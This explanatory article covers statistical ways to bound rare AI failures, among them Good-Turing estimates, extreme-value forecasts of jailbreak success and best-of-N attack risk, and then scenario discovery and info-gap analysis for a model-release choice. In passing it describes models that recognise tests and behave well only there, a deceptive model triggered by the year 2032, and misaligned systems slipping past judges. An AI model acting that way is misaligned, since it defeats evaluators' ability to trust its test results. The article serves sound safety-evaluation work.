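In a hypothetical test of 10,000 runs, a developer sorts the failures into kinds and finds 12 kinds that each occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

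This works because any of the 10,000 runs can be treated as if it came last. It would then have revealed a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 12 runs. A run chosen at random therefore had a 12 in 10,000 chance of showing a kind of failure absent from the other 9,999, and the next run should have about the same chance of showing a new one.

Of a million uses, about 1,200 would produce a kind of failure that the tests had missed. The estimate doesn't distinguish between one such kind occurring 1,200 times and 1,200 different kinds occurring once each.

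The estimate is also not an upper limit. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, review proofs that it is very nearly right on average, but that its worst-case error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. For 10,000 runs, that error is on the order of one percentage point, several times the estimate of 0.12%. They also used a search algorithm to construct estimators suited to the data at hand, whose average squared error was about 80% of the original's.

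*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the idea into software testing by treating program behaviours like species in a rainforest. An ecologist who finds many insect species only once can infer that the forest holds many more she hasn't seen. A fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, collects behaviours in much the same way, such as the path each input takes through the program's code.

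This lets testers put an upper limit on the risk of bugs before anyone has found one. The first bug would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input triggers a bug can't exceed the chance that it does something new. Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs, with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found reasonably low bias and high precision.

The original formula can fail when one trial produces many new things together. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) illustrate this with an imaginary program that has a rarely used branch about 1,000 steps long. When the hundredth input enters that branch for the first time, the number of steps seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible. Their correction instead counts the inputs that contain at least one step seen exactly once.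 There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

On eight real programs, the correction cut the median error to about one-fifth of its original size. With it, a tester who planned to stop when the estimated risk fell below a chosen level would have wasted about one-seventh as much time. On four programs with actual bugs, the correction reduced the error by a factor of 10 to 100, but the estimates were still roughly 40 to 350 times too high. They err on the safe side because most new behaviour isn't a bug.

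Adaptive testing makes the chance of a discovery harder to estimate. Many fuzzers learn from each input and steer towards promising ones, so the chance keeps changing. One existing estimator put it at least a hundred times too low for every program. The corrected version of another erred on the safe side, but its estimate for one program was thousands of times too high. Red teams also adapt, so the simple formula is unsuitable for their results.

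To use these estimates for language models, testers must also decide what counts as a kind. In conventional software, it is natural to define kinds by which parts of the code an input runs. A language model runs much the same calculations for every reply, so testers have to invent categories of behaviour, and the estimate depends on them. If they sort every reply into "harmful" or "harmless", they will soon have seen both many times, and the formula will imply that no new kinds remain.

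### Forecasting failures from near misses

If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, a test that asks once will probably record a pass, without showing that the model sometimes complies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the model's chance of complying with each request in a small test to predict the worst result in a large deployment.

They first measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then take the ten highest values in the test and look at how the maximum grows with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that −log Q(n) should fall as a power of n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds.

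In a made-up case, the one-in-100 prompt succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 prompt with probability 10⁻³. The exponent halves from −6 to −3 as the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be −1.5 at 10,000 prompts and −0.75 at 100,000. The worst prompt would then succeed about 3% of the time in a deployment of 10,000 prompts and 18% in one of 100,000, even though a test of 1,000 prompts might have produced no failures.

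Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all their settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000, that rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same help.

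A forecast of this kind is useful for planning but shouldn't serve as a ceiling. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that the worst of n prompts will exceed Q(n) about 63% of the time, even if the forecast of Q(n) is perfect. They also analysed the errors mathematically and found that the method usually predicts too much risk, but can predict too little when the test misses a rare group of very dangerous prompts that turns up after release.

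An unlisted failure may well come from a rare group of prompts that is separate from the ordinary population. If one prompt in 30,000 belongs to that group, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 97% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about three. When the test contains none, its ten worst prompts all come from the ordinary population, and no curve fitted to them will reveal the rare group.

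Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures become easier to forecast. In two small experiments, one with a language model guarding a password and one with an agent crossing a hazardous grid, this substantially reduced the forecast error. Training for predictability alone often made models predictable by making them worse, so the researchers had to prevent this. They also built the rare dangerous cases into the training data, so the experiments don't show that the method works for dangers nobody has thought to include.

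Other researchers have reduced the computation needed to measure a rare failure on a given prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models the same 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times.

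To estimate a model's failure rate with fewer samples, researchers alter its internal activity to make an unsafe version and sample from that. They weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10 from the unsafe version and 1 in 10,000 from the original counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition.

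The researchers also found that the result for one prompt is a poor predictor of results for similar prompts. When another model reworded the requests without trying to trick the model being tested, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

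In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a version whose refusals have been removed. They measure how often blends of different strengths comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate the trend to the original model. The method identified which prompts would eventually get the model to comply, using up to 30 times fewer samples than repeatedly prompting the original model. They tested it on one small model, Qwen 3 4B, and it relies on a straight-line trend that they observed but that no theory explains.

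*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk from attackers who keep trying. It uses the results of 100 attempts at each request in a harmful set to predict how many of the requests will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The share of requests that still haven't succeeded shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If 20% remain after 100 attempts and the power is 0.3, then 20% × (100/1,000)⁰·³, or about 10%, will remain after 1,000. Across three attack methods and two models, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler calculation. However, the power is estimated from the requests tested and could differ for another set.

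This work makes it easier to measure how often an already defined behaviour occurs, which is valuable for listed risks but less so for unlisted ones.

### Where the ceilings stop holding

Any upper limit based on testing depends on how the tests relate to real use. The table uses hypothetical situations to show what happens to the result of 100,000 tests without a failure when one assumption at a time is wrong.

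| Situation | Ceiling on the failure rate | Failures possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| The scorer misses half of all failures | 0.006% | 60,000 |
| Prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones | 0.01% | about 100,000 |
| One use in 1,000 is unlike anything in the tests | 0.103% | about 1 million |
| The model recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in them | 0.3% | 3 million |

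Testing can't lower the upper limit on the failure rate below the share of uses about which the tests provide no evidence. If that share is one use in 1,000, all of those uses might fail, and another million tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular test suites with 9,089 real user queries. By a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most of those queries were ordinary, however, so the comparison doesn't show how well the suites represent real attacks.

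Jones and colleagues suggest drawing tests from past usage or a small trial release, and updating forecasts as real queries arrive. This helps with gradual changes, but it wouldn't have helped with emergent misalignment, where the customer changed the model itself.

Test results are not independent when prompts resemble one another, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse another. A common approximate correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 100,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 29,000 independent ones.

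Repeated answers to the same prompt raise the same problem. Kaur describes a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. One of the four produced harmful answers in about half its samples, so the 1,640 answers were not independent trials.

The scorer matters most for failures nobody has listed. If it misses half of all failures at random, the upper limit only doubles. But it may miss every case of an unfamiliar kind of harm, and then testing puts no upper limit on that harm. Some of the tests by Jones and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance, which was reasonable for their purpose but would miss harmful answers without the keyword. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and warn that judges make mistakes and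 that a capable misaligned system could produce harm the judges fail to detect. A broader definition of failure helps because a scorer that flags anything odd has some chance of catching unfamiliar harms, though it also produces many false alarms for people to check.

An upper limit is hardest to set when a model can tell that someone is testing it. In the table's last row, only 1,000 of the 100,000 tests show how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real. If it recognised every test, a clean record would put no upper limit on how often it fails elsewhere. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

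Test awareness also weakens expert red teaming. The hypothetical campaign above succeeded against 90% of dangerous models, but a laboratory would have measured that rate on a reference model with no reason to hide. If the campaign succeeded only 15% of the time against a dangerous model that recognised the test, a failed campaign would cut the odds of danger by about 6%, rather than by a factor of nine. Correcting for this requires knowing how often the model recognises tests and how it behaves when it does.

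Hilton, of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argued that examining a model's internals is more promising for such cases than watching its outputs. But in his team's experiments on very small models, the best sampling-based methods still did better.

### How bad would the failure be?

All these methods address the frequency of failures, not their severity. Under the rule of three, a rude reply and working instructions for a nerve agent each count as one failure. The Good–Turing estimate likewise counts kinds of failure without regard to severity. Even if the 12 kinds seen once in 10,000 runs were all garbled sentences, the next new kind could be a catastrophe.

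A limit on how often failures occur limits total losses only if something else caps the damage from each failure. If 100,000 clean tests support a ceiling of 30,000 failures in a billion uses, and an AI agent can lose at most $500 in any one use, then the total loss from those failures is at most $15 million. If a single failure could start an epidemic, the same tests would put no useful limit on the harm.

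## How does scenario discovery find the conditions in which a policy fails?

Even with good test results, a developer's decision about how to release a model depends partly on things no test measures, such as how many people will try to misuse it. RAND designed robust decision making (RDM) for choices like this. Analysts test each policy in many simulated futures, find where it fails and revise it. Scenario discovery is the step in which they search the simulation results for a simple description of the conditions in which a policy fails.

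### Using a model without trusting its predictions

RDM grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of war. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British task force needed two months to get there, and everyone already knew which forces would fight. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions.

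Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, later gave this use of models a clearer purpose. An exploratory model traces the consequences of many different assumptions, and nobody has to believe any single run. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) applied the idea to long-term policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They asked which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring.

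An RDM analysis starts by listing the uncertainties that decision makers can't control, the policies they could adopt, the relations that connect policies and uncertainties to results, and the measures used to judge whether a result is acceptable. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Lima Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) used this framework to study whether more greenery would reduce stress in Copenhagen. The policy was the greenery, the measure was stress, and the relations came from a model based on people's emotional responses during an outdoor experiment in Lisbon. Dense surroundings, crowding and some personality traits could make the greenery less effective.

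Analysts then run the model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different combination of values for the uncertain inputs. Each combination is called a future. Analysts usually spread the futures evenly over the ranges they consider plausible, without deciding which are more likely. People can consider probabilities later, when they ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be before they preferred a different policy. Leaving probabilities until then lets groups study the same results even if they disagree about which futures are likely.

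In an early example, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax with a tax combined with subsidies for low-carbon technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they kept only futures consistent with economic and energy data from 1950 to 2000. Emissions by the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten across the 1,611 futures they used. The combined policy did better than the tax alone, except where new technologies spread easily or climate damage was small. They had studied only a few of the 30 inputs closely, so they ran a computer search over the rest for a future that would contradict this conclusion, and found none. Water agencies later used RDM too.

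### An invented choice between two ways to release a model

The invented developer from earlier can let anyone download its model (open release) or let approved customers use it on the developer's own computers (vetted access). Let L be the number of dangerous attempts a year, and q the share of attempts that get past the safeguards under open release. Approved customers get a less restricted version of the model, so the share is 0.0003 under vetted access. The developer monitors these customers and is confident of that figure. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then about

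L × q under open release, and L × 0.0003 under vetted access.

The developer's best estimates are 10 for L and 0.0001 for q. They give a chance of 0.001 under open release and 0.003 under vetted access. Both are below the tolerated 0.01, and open release looks three times safer.

But the developer isn't sure of L or q. Its analysts sample L from 1 to 100 and q from 0.00001 to 0.01, evenly on logarithmic scales, so futures with 1 to 10 attempts are as common as futures with 10 to 100. A policy fails in any future where the yearly chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.01. Open release fails in 33% of the futures and vetted access in 24%. Vetted access fails only when there are more than 33 attempts a year. Open release can fail with far fewer attempts if the safeguards are weak. The analysts want a short description of when that happens.

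### Peeling away the safe futures

Scenario discovery usually uses the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), a general-purpose search algorithm that the statisticians Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It looks for a box, meaning a range of values for one or more inputs, that contains a high share of failures.

PRIM begins with a box that contains every run. It tests cuts that each remove a thin slice, such as a tenth of the runs, from the top or bottom of one input's range, and makes the cut that leaves the box with the highest proportion of failures among its remaining runs. It then repeats this on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut has a limited effect.

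In the invented example, PRIM has four possible first cuts. Removing the lowest tenth of the range of q raises the share of failures from 33.3% to 37.0%. This cut removes no failures, because at those values the chance of catastrophe stays below the limit even with 100 attempts a year. Removing the lowest tenth of the range of L discards a few failures, so it raises the share only to 36.7%. Cutting from the top of either range would lower the share. PRIM therefore starts by removing the lowest values of q.

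After peeling, the algorithm moves on to pasting. An early cut may have removed too much, so the algorithm tries adding slices back and keeps them as long as the share of failures in the box doesn't fall.

PRIM produces a series of boxes, each inside the one before, and the analysts choose among them using two main measures:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box.

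With small slices and many runs, peeling in the invented example passes close to these three boxes:

| Box for open release | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| q above 0.0001 | 100% | 50% |
| L above 3.2 and q above 0.00032 | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| L above 10 and q above 0.001 | 50% | 100% |

Suppose a policy fails in 800 of 2,400 futures. The middle box contains 900 futures, and the policy fails in 700 of them, so the box's coverage is 700/800 and its density is 700/900. The largest box contains all 800 failures, but also 800 futures in which the policy succeeds. The smallest box contains only failures, but only 400 of the 800.

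Analysts also want a box that people can understand, and they usually judge this by how many inputs it restricts. Bryant (2009) notes in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that these aims generally conflict and that no formula settles the choice for every purpose. In experiments reported in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015), users preferred more accurate scenarios.

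For the middle box, the best estimate of L is already above 3.2, so the developer's main concern is whether q could be more than about three times its best estimate.

It also suggests a revised policy. The developer could start with vetted access, estimate q in tests, and switch to open release only if the estimate was below 0.0003. This policy fails in only 14% of the same futures. All the remaining failures involve more than 33 attempts a year, so the next revision might try to reduce attempts. However, the 14% assumes that the tests measure q accurately. By the rule of three, supporting a ceiling of 0.0003 would take about 10,000 complete trial attacks without a success.

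### The original case

In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert demonstrated scenario discovery on a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) describes the aim as finding the conditions in which the policy would cost too much. The model had nine uncertain inputs, including the supply of cheap biomass (450 to 1,000 million tons) and the cost of producing biofuel ($67 to $134 a unit). Bryant and Lempert ran it 882 times.

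*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the widely used software package EMA Workbench, repeats the analysis on the original data. Its figures differ slightly from those in the 2010 article because the software makes some cuts differently. The policy was too expensive in 89 of the 882 runs, or about 10%. PRIM found a box of 87 runs that contained 67 of these failures, for a coverage of 75% and a density of 77%.

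Four conditions defined the box. The supply of cheap biomass was below 756 million tons, biomass beyond that supply cost more than $150 a ton, drivers cut their fuel use only a little when prices rose, and biofuel cost more than $73 a unit to produce. The last condition excluded very little of the range and was not statistically significant. Without it, coverage rose to 76% and density fell to 72%.

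This result is useful because someone who has never seen the model can understand that the policy becomes expensive when biomass is scarce and drivers keep buying fuel. But 21 failures remained outside the simpler box, and PRIM couldn't find a second box that described them well enough. A government that prepared only for the conditions in the box would have no plan for nearly a quarter of the known failures.

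### A third of the futures is not a one-in-three chance

A policy that "fails in 33% of futures" fails in 33% of the futures that the analysts chose to sample. The percentage changes when they choose a different set, so it is not a 33% chance of failure.

| How the analysts sample the invented example | Open release fails | Vetted access fails |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 33% | 24% |
| q goes up to 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 12.5% | 24% |
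| Same ranges, but evenly on ordinary scales | 95% | 67% |

Lowering the top of the range for q reverses the order of the policies, although nothing about the model or its users has changed. Sampling on an ordinary scale makes both policies look terrible because most of the futures then have more than 30 attempts a year. Density also depends on these choices, so a density of 77.8% doesn't mean that open release has a 77.8% chance of failing if L and q are inside the box.

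Open release fails when L × q exceeds 0.01, whatever ranges the analysts sample. The ranges determine what share of the sampled cases falls on each side of that boundary. Scenario discovery is therefore safer for describing when a policy fails than for ranking policies by how often they fail.

Torres Lahoz and colleagues write that scenarios aim to "bound" the future instead of predicting it. In the invented example, the boundary separates acceptable futures from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

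### When the boxes go wrong

Bryant's 2009 talk listed several unsolved problems, including how to sample the futures, how to describe failures that don't fit a box, and what to do when a model is slow to run. Researchers have since worked on all of these.

A box may depend too much on which futures happen to be in the sample, because each slice contains fewer runs as PRIM peels. When 87 of the 882 biofuel runs were left, a slice of one tenth would contain only about nine. If half the futures in such a slice were failures, an estimate of that share from nine runs would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so PRIM could easily cut the wrong slice.

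One check is to repeat the search on random resamples of the data. The EMA Workbench tutorial did this ten times for the biofuel case. Biomass supply, biomass price and drivers' response to prices appeared in the box every time, while biofuel yield appeared only twice. An analyst can therefore trust the first three conditions more than biofuel yield.

*Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) proposes a way to do scenario discovery with fewer simulations. Analysts train a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, on a small set of simulations. They use it to predict the results of many more futures, then run PRIM on the predictions. In tests on simulations of an electrical grid and 32 mathematical functions, this reduced the number of simulations needed by 75% on average. The random forest can still be wrong where the original runs were sparse,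 and PRIM would then draw a box around futures that the forest had mispredicted.

The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Torres Lahoz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb based on

J = n^(1/k),

where n is the number of runs and k the number of uncertain inputs. J is roughly how many values of each input the runs would cover if they formed a grid, and it should be at least 1.5 to 3. The biofuel study had a J of about 2.1. With 30 inputs, a J of 1.5 would take about 190,000 runs and a J of 2 about a billion. Torres Lahoz and colleagues propose choosing new runs inside or at the edges of the box PRIM has already found, where they are likely to be most informative. This saves time, but it could miss a separate group of failures far from the first box.

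Some sets of failures also aren't box-shaped. In the invented example, the boundary is a diagonal line on logarithmic scales, so no box has both full coverage and full density. Some researchers rotate the axes before running PRIM, so that a box can restrict a combination of inputs. In this example, the single condition "L × q above 0.01" would then capture every failure and nothing else.

Most combinations are harder to explain to a minister or a board. An economic model might give a condition such as 0.6 times growth, minus 0.4 times the fuel price, plus 1.2 times investment risk. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) tested a method that allows slanted boundaries on artificial shapes, including a star and a barbell, for which they knew the right answer. The method did no better than PRIM or CART, an older method that splits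 the data into a tree of smaller boxes. They also point out that real models often have blurred boundaries, because the result depends partly on chance or a tiny change in an input can alter it.

Categorical inputs cause a different problem. Removing a category such as "attackers backed by a government" might discard a third of the runs, while a cut to a numerical input removes far fewer. A rule based only on the share of failures among the remaining runs tends to favour the larger cut. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested a rule that divides the improvement in that share by the number of runs removed. In 20,000 runs of a model of Europe's energy system with 46 uncertain inputs, this rule gave better combinations of coverage and density.

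Correlated inputs are harder to correct for. The invented analysts sample L and q independently, but a working method for getting past the safeguards could spread online and increase both. Their sample would then contain too few futures in which both values are high. Analysts can add a variable for the common cause or sample only combinations that make sense together, but either fix requires them to know about the connection first. Rozenberg and colleagues used the second fix with a model of the world economy. They grouped its inputs into four themes, wrote consistent sets of assumptions for each, and ran 286 combinations.

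### What no box can contain

Scenario discovery can reveal a failure that nobody had thought of, if the failure comes from an unexpected combination of inputs already in the model. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen consider this an advantage over traditional scenario planning, in which people reduce a long list of uncertainties to a few main factors before they look at any consequences. A scenario workshop might discard drivers' response to fuel prices as a detail, whereas PRIM kept it because it affected the results.

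But a box can only be defined by variables that are in the simulation. Suppose people who download the invented developer's model fine-tune it, and this adds a yearly chance m of catastrophe through something like emergent misalignment, which the developer has never considered. If m is 0.02, open release fails in every future, but the calculated failure rate is still 33%. The box's coverage and density don't change either, and running a million more simulations wouldn't help, because they would all leave out m.

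Defenders of RDM reply that the first model is only a starting point. Critics and the people affected see the results and can object to what is missing, and analysts then run the cycle again. In *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, Bankes accepts that real institutions face changes nobody can forecast in detail, and recommends using many alternative models together with policies that adapt. RDM also borrows a technique called assumption-based planning, in which planners list the assumptions that would cause a plan to fail if they were false. A good candidate for the developer's list is the assumption that nobody changes the AI model after release.

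Adding m can change the results a lot. If the analysts sample it from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, open release fails in at least 56% of the futures. Vetted access still fails in 24%, assuming approved customers can't fine-tune the model. PRIM would now have a box, "m above 0.01", with a density of 100%.

This is a good answer to the charge that RDM treats its model as complete, but the cycle still depends on someone noticing the omission. A workshop of critics in 2024 would probably not have described emergent misalignment. They could have added a vaguer variable for harm from changes made after release, which would cover emergent misalignment without anyone having to predict it. Its range would be hard to choose, though. If the analysts let m go only up to 0.001, it would hardly affect the result, and they could not learn from the simulations that the range was too low.

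### How much of this exists for AI?

Scenario discovery has been used very little for AI policy, though some researchers have proposed exploratory modelling for it. RAND has also written scenarios about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and run games in which players act as officials during an AI crisis. Games and written scenarios can bring up problems that a modeller would leave out, but they cover only a handful of stories. Scenario discovery needs a model that can simulate many futures, a definition of failure and a search through the results. Hardly any work on AI has all three. As of 2026, the suitability of robust decision making for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) is largely untested.

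One obstacle is that there are few risk models to run. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. They describe an approach similar to PRA that could provide a starting point. Researchers have already used it to build nine models of cybersecurity risk. An RDM analyst could run these models over wide ranges of inputs and search for the conditions in which a release policy fails.

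Loss of control would be much harder to simulate because researchers disagree about the causal model itself. An RDM analysis would need rival models built by people on each side, and a policy would count as robust only if it performed acceptably in all of them.

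## How does info-gap analysis measure the error a policy can survive?

Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate can be before a policy misses its minimum requirement. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method for decisions in which nobody has reliable probabilities or knows how large the error could be. Scenario discovery, by contrast, needs a range for each uncertain input, and in the invented example the choice of range determined which release policy failed more often.

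### Letting the error grow

Suppose an electricity retailer buys power at a changing market price and sells it to households at a fixed one. It has a price forecast and a spending limit. *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems* (Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi, 2019) describes how such a retailer can calculate the largest rise above the forecast that its budget would cover, without knowing how likely that rise is.

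*Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) builds the method from a system model, a requirement and a description of the uncertainty. The system model turns a decision and a set of inputs into a result, and the requirement is the worst result the decision maker will accept. The description of uncertainty is a family of sets of possible inputs, U(h), where h, the horizon of uncertainty, is the size of the error allowed around the best estimate. At h = 0 the set contains only the best estimate. Each larger set contains all the smaller ones, and there is no largest set.

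The robustness of a policy is the largest horizon at which every possibility in the set still meets the requirement:

robustness = max { h : the worst result in U(h) is acceptable }.

Users of the method prefer the policy with the higher robustness. The sets have no probabilities attached, so the model itself does not imply that the truth is more likely to be near the estimate than far from it.

Ben-Haim also defines opportuneness, the smallest horizon at which a result much better than expected becomes possible. The retailer might ask how far the price would have to fall for it to make an unusually large profit. A low score is good because a small error in the right direction would be enough.

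### The two release policies

The invented developer's best estimates are that there are 10 dangerous attempts a year (L) and that a share of 0.0001 of them gets past the safeguards under open release (q). At horizon h, L can be anywhere from 10/(1 + h) to 10 × (1 + h), and q anywhere from 0.0001/(1 + h) to 0.0001 × (1 + h). A horizon of 1 allows each estimate to be wrong by up to a factor of two, and a horizon of 2 by up to a factor of three. The share under vetted access stays at 0.0003 because the developer is confident of it.

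The worst case in each set has the uncertain inputs at the top of their ranges, so the yearly chance of catastrophe is at most

0.001 × (1 + h)² under open release, and 0.003 × (1 + h) under vetted access.

At the tolerated chance of 0.01, open release meets the requirement until (1 + h)² reaches 10, so its robustness is 2.16. Vetted access meets it until 1 + h reaches 3.33, so its robustness is 2.33. Repeating the calculation for other tolerated chances gives each policy's robustness curve.

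| Tolerated yearly chance | Robustness of open release | Robustness of vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 (fails even at the best estimate) |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.009 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.02 | 3.47 | 5.67 |

Neither policy has any robustness when the limit equals its predicted result. Open release has a predicted chance of 0.001, so a developer who promises exactly 0.001 will break the promise if the estimate of either L or q is even slightly too low and the other is not too high. Ben-Haim uses this property to argue against choosing policies by their predicted results alone.

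Open release does far better on opportuneness. Both estimates would have to be too high by a factor of 1.41 for the chance to fall to 0.0005 a year under open release, which is a horizon of 0.41. Under vetted access, L would have to be too high by a factor of six, which is a horizon of 5.

On a plot of L against q with logarithmic scales, each set is a square centred on the best estimates. The square grows until its upper right corner touches the diagonal line L × q = 0.01, where open release begins to fail. Info-gap analysis stops at this first failure instead of searching the whole plot for failures, as scenario discovery did.

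### Why the preference reverses

The robustness curves cross at a limit of 0.009. By this measure, a developer who tolerates a yearly chance of 0.01 should choose vetted access, and one who tolerates 0.005 should choose open release.

Open release has the lower predicted risk, but that risk depends on the product of two uncertain numbers. If both numbers are actually three times their estimates, the risk is nine times the prediction, while the risk under vetted access only triples. Ben-Haim proved that, for linear models, two robustness curves cross only if the option with the better prediction is also more sensitive to error. The invented example isn't linear, but its curves cross for the same reason.

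In this example, the more cautious developer ends up with the less predictable policy. At a limit of 0.005, the predicted risk of vetted access is already 60% of the limit, so a modest error in L is enough to push the risk over it. At a limit of 0.01, the margin is larger, and the slower growth of risk under vetted access matters more than its higher predicted risk.

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this type of choice an innovation dilemma, in which one option looks better but is much less familiar. The right choice depends on how good a result the decision maker needs. There is little reason to gamble on the new option if the familiar one reliably meets that need, but the gamble may be worth taking if it doesn't. Technion's *Environmental Regulation* page lists an application of this idea to managing an invasive moth in California.

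The ranking also depends on how the analysts scale the errors. Ben-Haim's models can give each input its own weight, so a given horizon permits a larger error in a poorly known input than in a well-known one. Suppose the developer considers q three times as uncertain as L and lets it rise to 0.0001 × (1 + 3h). The robustness of open release at 0.01 then falls from 2.16 to 1.19, and the two policies tie at 0.005 instead of 0.009. The method avoids probabilities, but analysts must still judge which estimates deserve more trust.

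### Sniedovich's case against the method

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised info-gap analysis since 2006 and calls it "voodoo decision making". He argues that it is a disguised version of an old rule, and that it is unsuitable when the estimate may be badly wrong because it examines only values near the estimate.

Info-gap analysis is a special case of maximin, a decision rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Sniedovich (2007) proved the connection in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, although Ben-Haim had presented info-gap analysis as radically different from existing theories.

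The proof works like a game. The developer chooses a policy and names a horizon h. An opponent then chooses the worst inputs within that horizon. If the policy still meets its limit, the developer scores h, and if not, the developer scores zero. The best guaranteed score is

max over policies and horizons of [ min over inputs in U(h) of h × (1 if the limit holds, 0 if it doesn't) ].

Suppose the limit is 0.01. Under open release, the worst-case chance is 0.009 at a horizon of 2, which is within the limit, but rises to 0.016 at a horizon of 3. The policy's robustness is 2.16, the largest horizon at which the worst-case chance stays within the limit.

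Ben-Haim answers that maximin and info-gap analysis can favour different policies given the same information. Suppose the developer knows that neither estimate is wrong by more than a factor of five. The worst-case chance is then 0.025 under open release and 0.015 under vetted access, so ordinary maximin favours vetted access. If the limit is 0.005, info-gap analysis favours open release, because open release stays within the limit under larger errors than vetted access does.

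Both men are right about the mathematics. Ordinary maximin compares policies by their worst damage, while the game in the proof compares them by their horizons. Some users of the method accept the connection, including ecologists quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011), who wrote that it "generalizes the maximin strategy". The dispute affects whether the method can be called new, but being a form of maximin is not in itself a defect. Sniedovich writes that the method's flaw lies elsewhere and that other fields use maximin properly.

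*A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) makes a more damaging point about info-gap's type of maximin by equating its robustness with the radius of stability, the distance from a chosen point to the nearest point at which a system stops working. *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) traces the term to a 1957 work on stars, which used it for the distance beyond which external forces sweep the stars away. Engineers use the radius to determine how much they can disturb a system near its normal operating point, but it doesn't measure how well the system works under very different conditions.

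Sniedovich also proved that a policy's robustness doesn't depend on how far the possible values extend beyond the first failure. In the invented example, open release scores 2.16 whether the largest possible q is five times its estimate or a thousand times, even though the wider range means more uncertainty.

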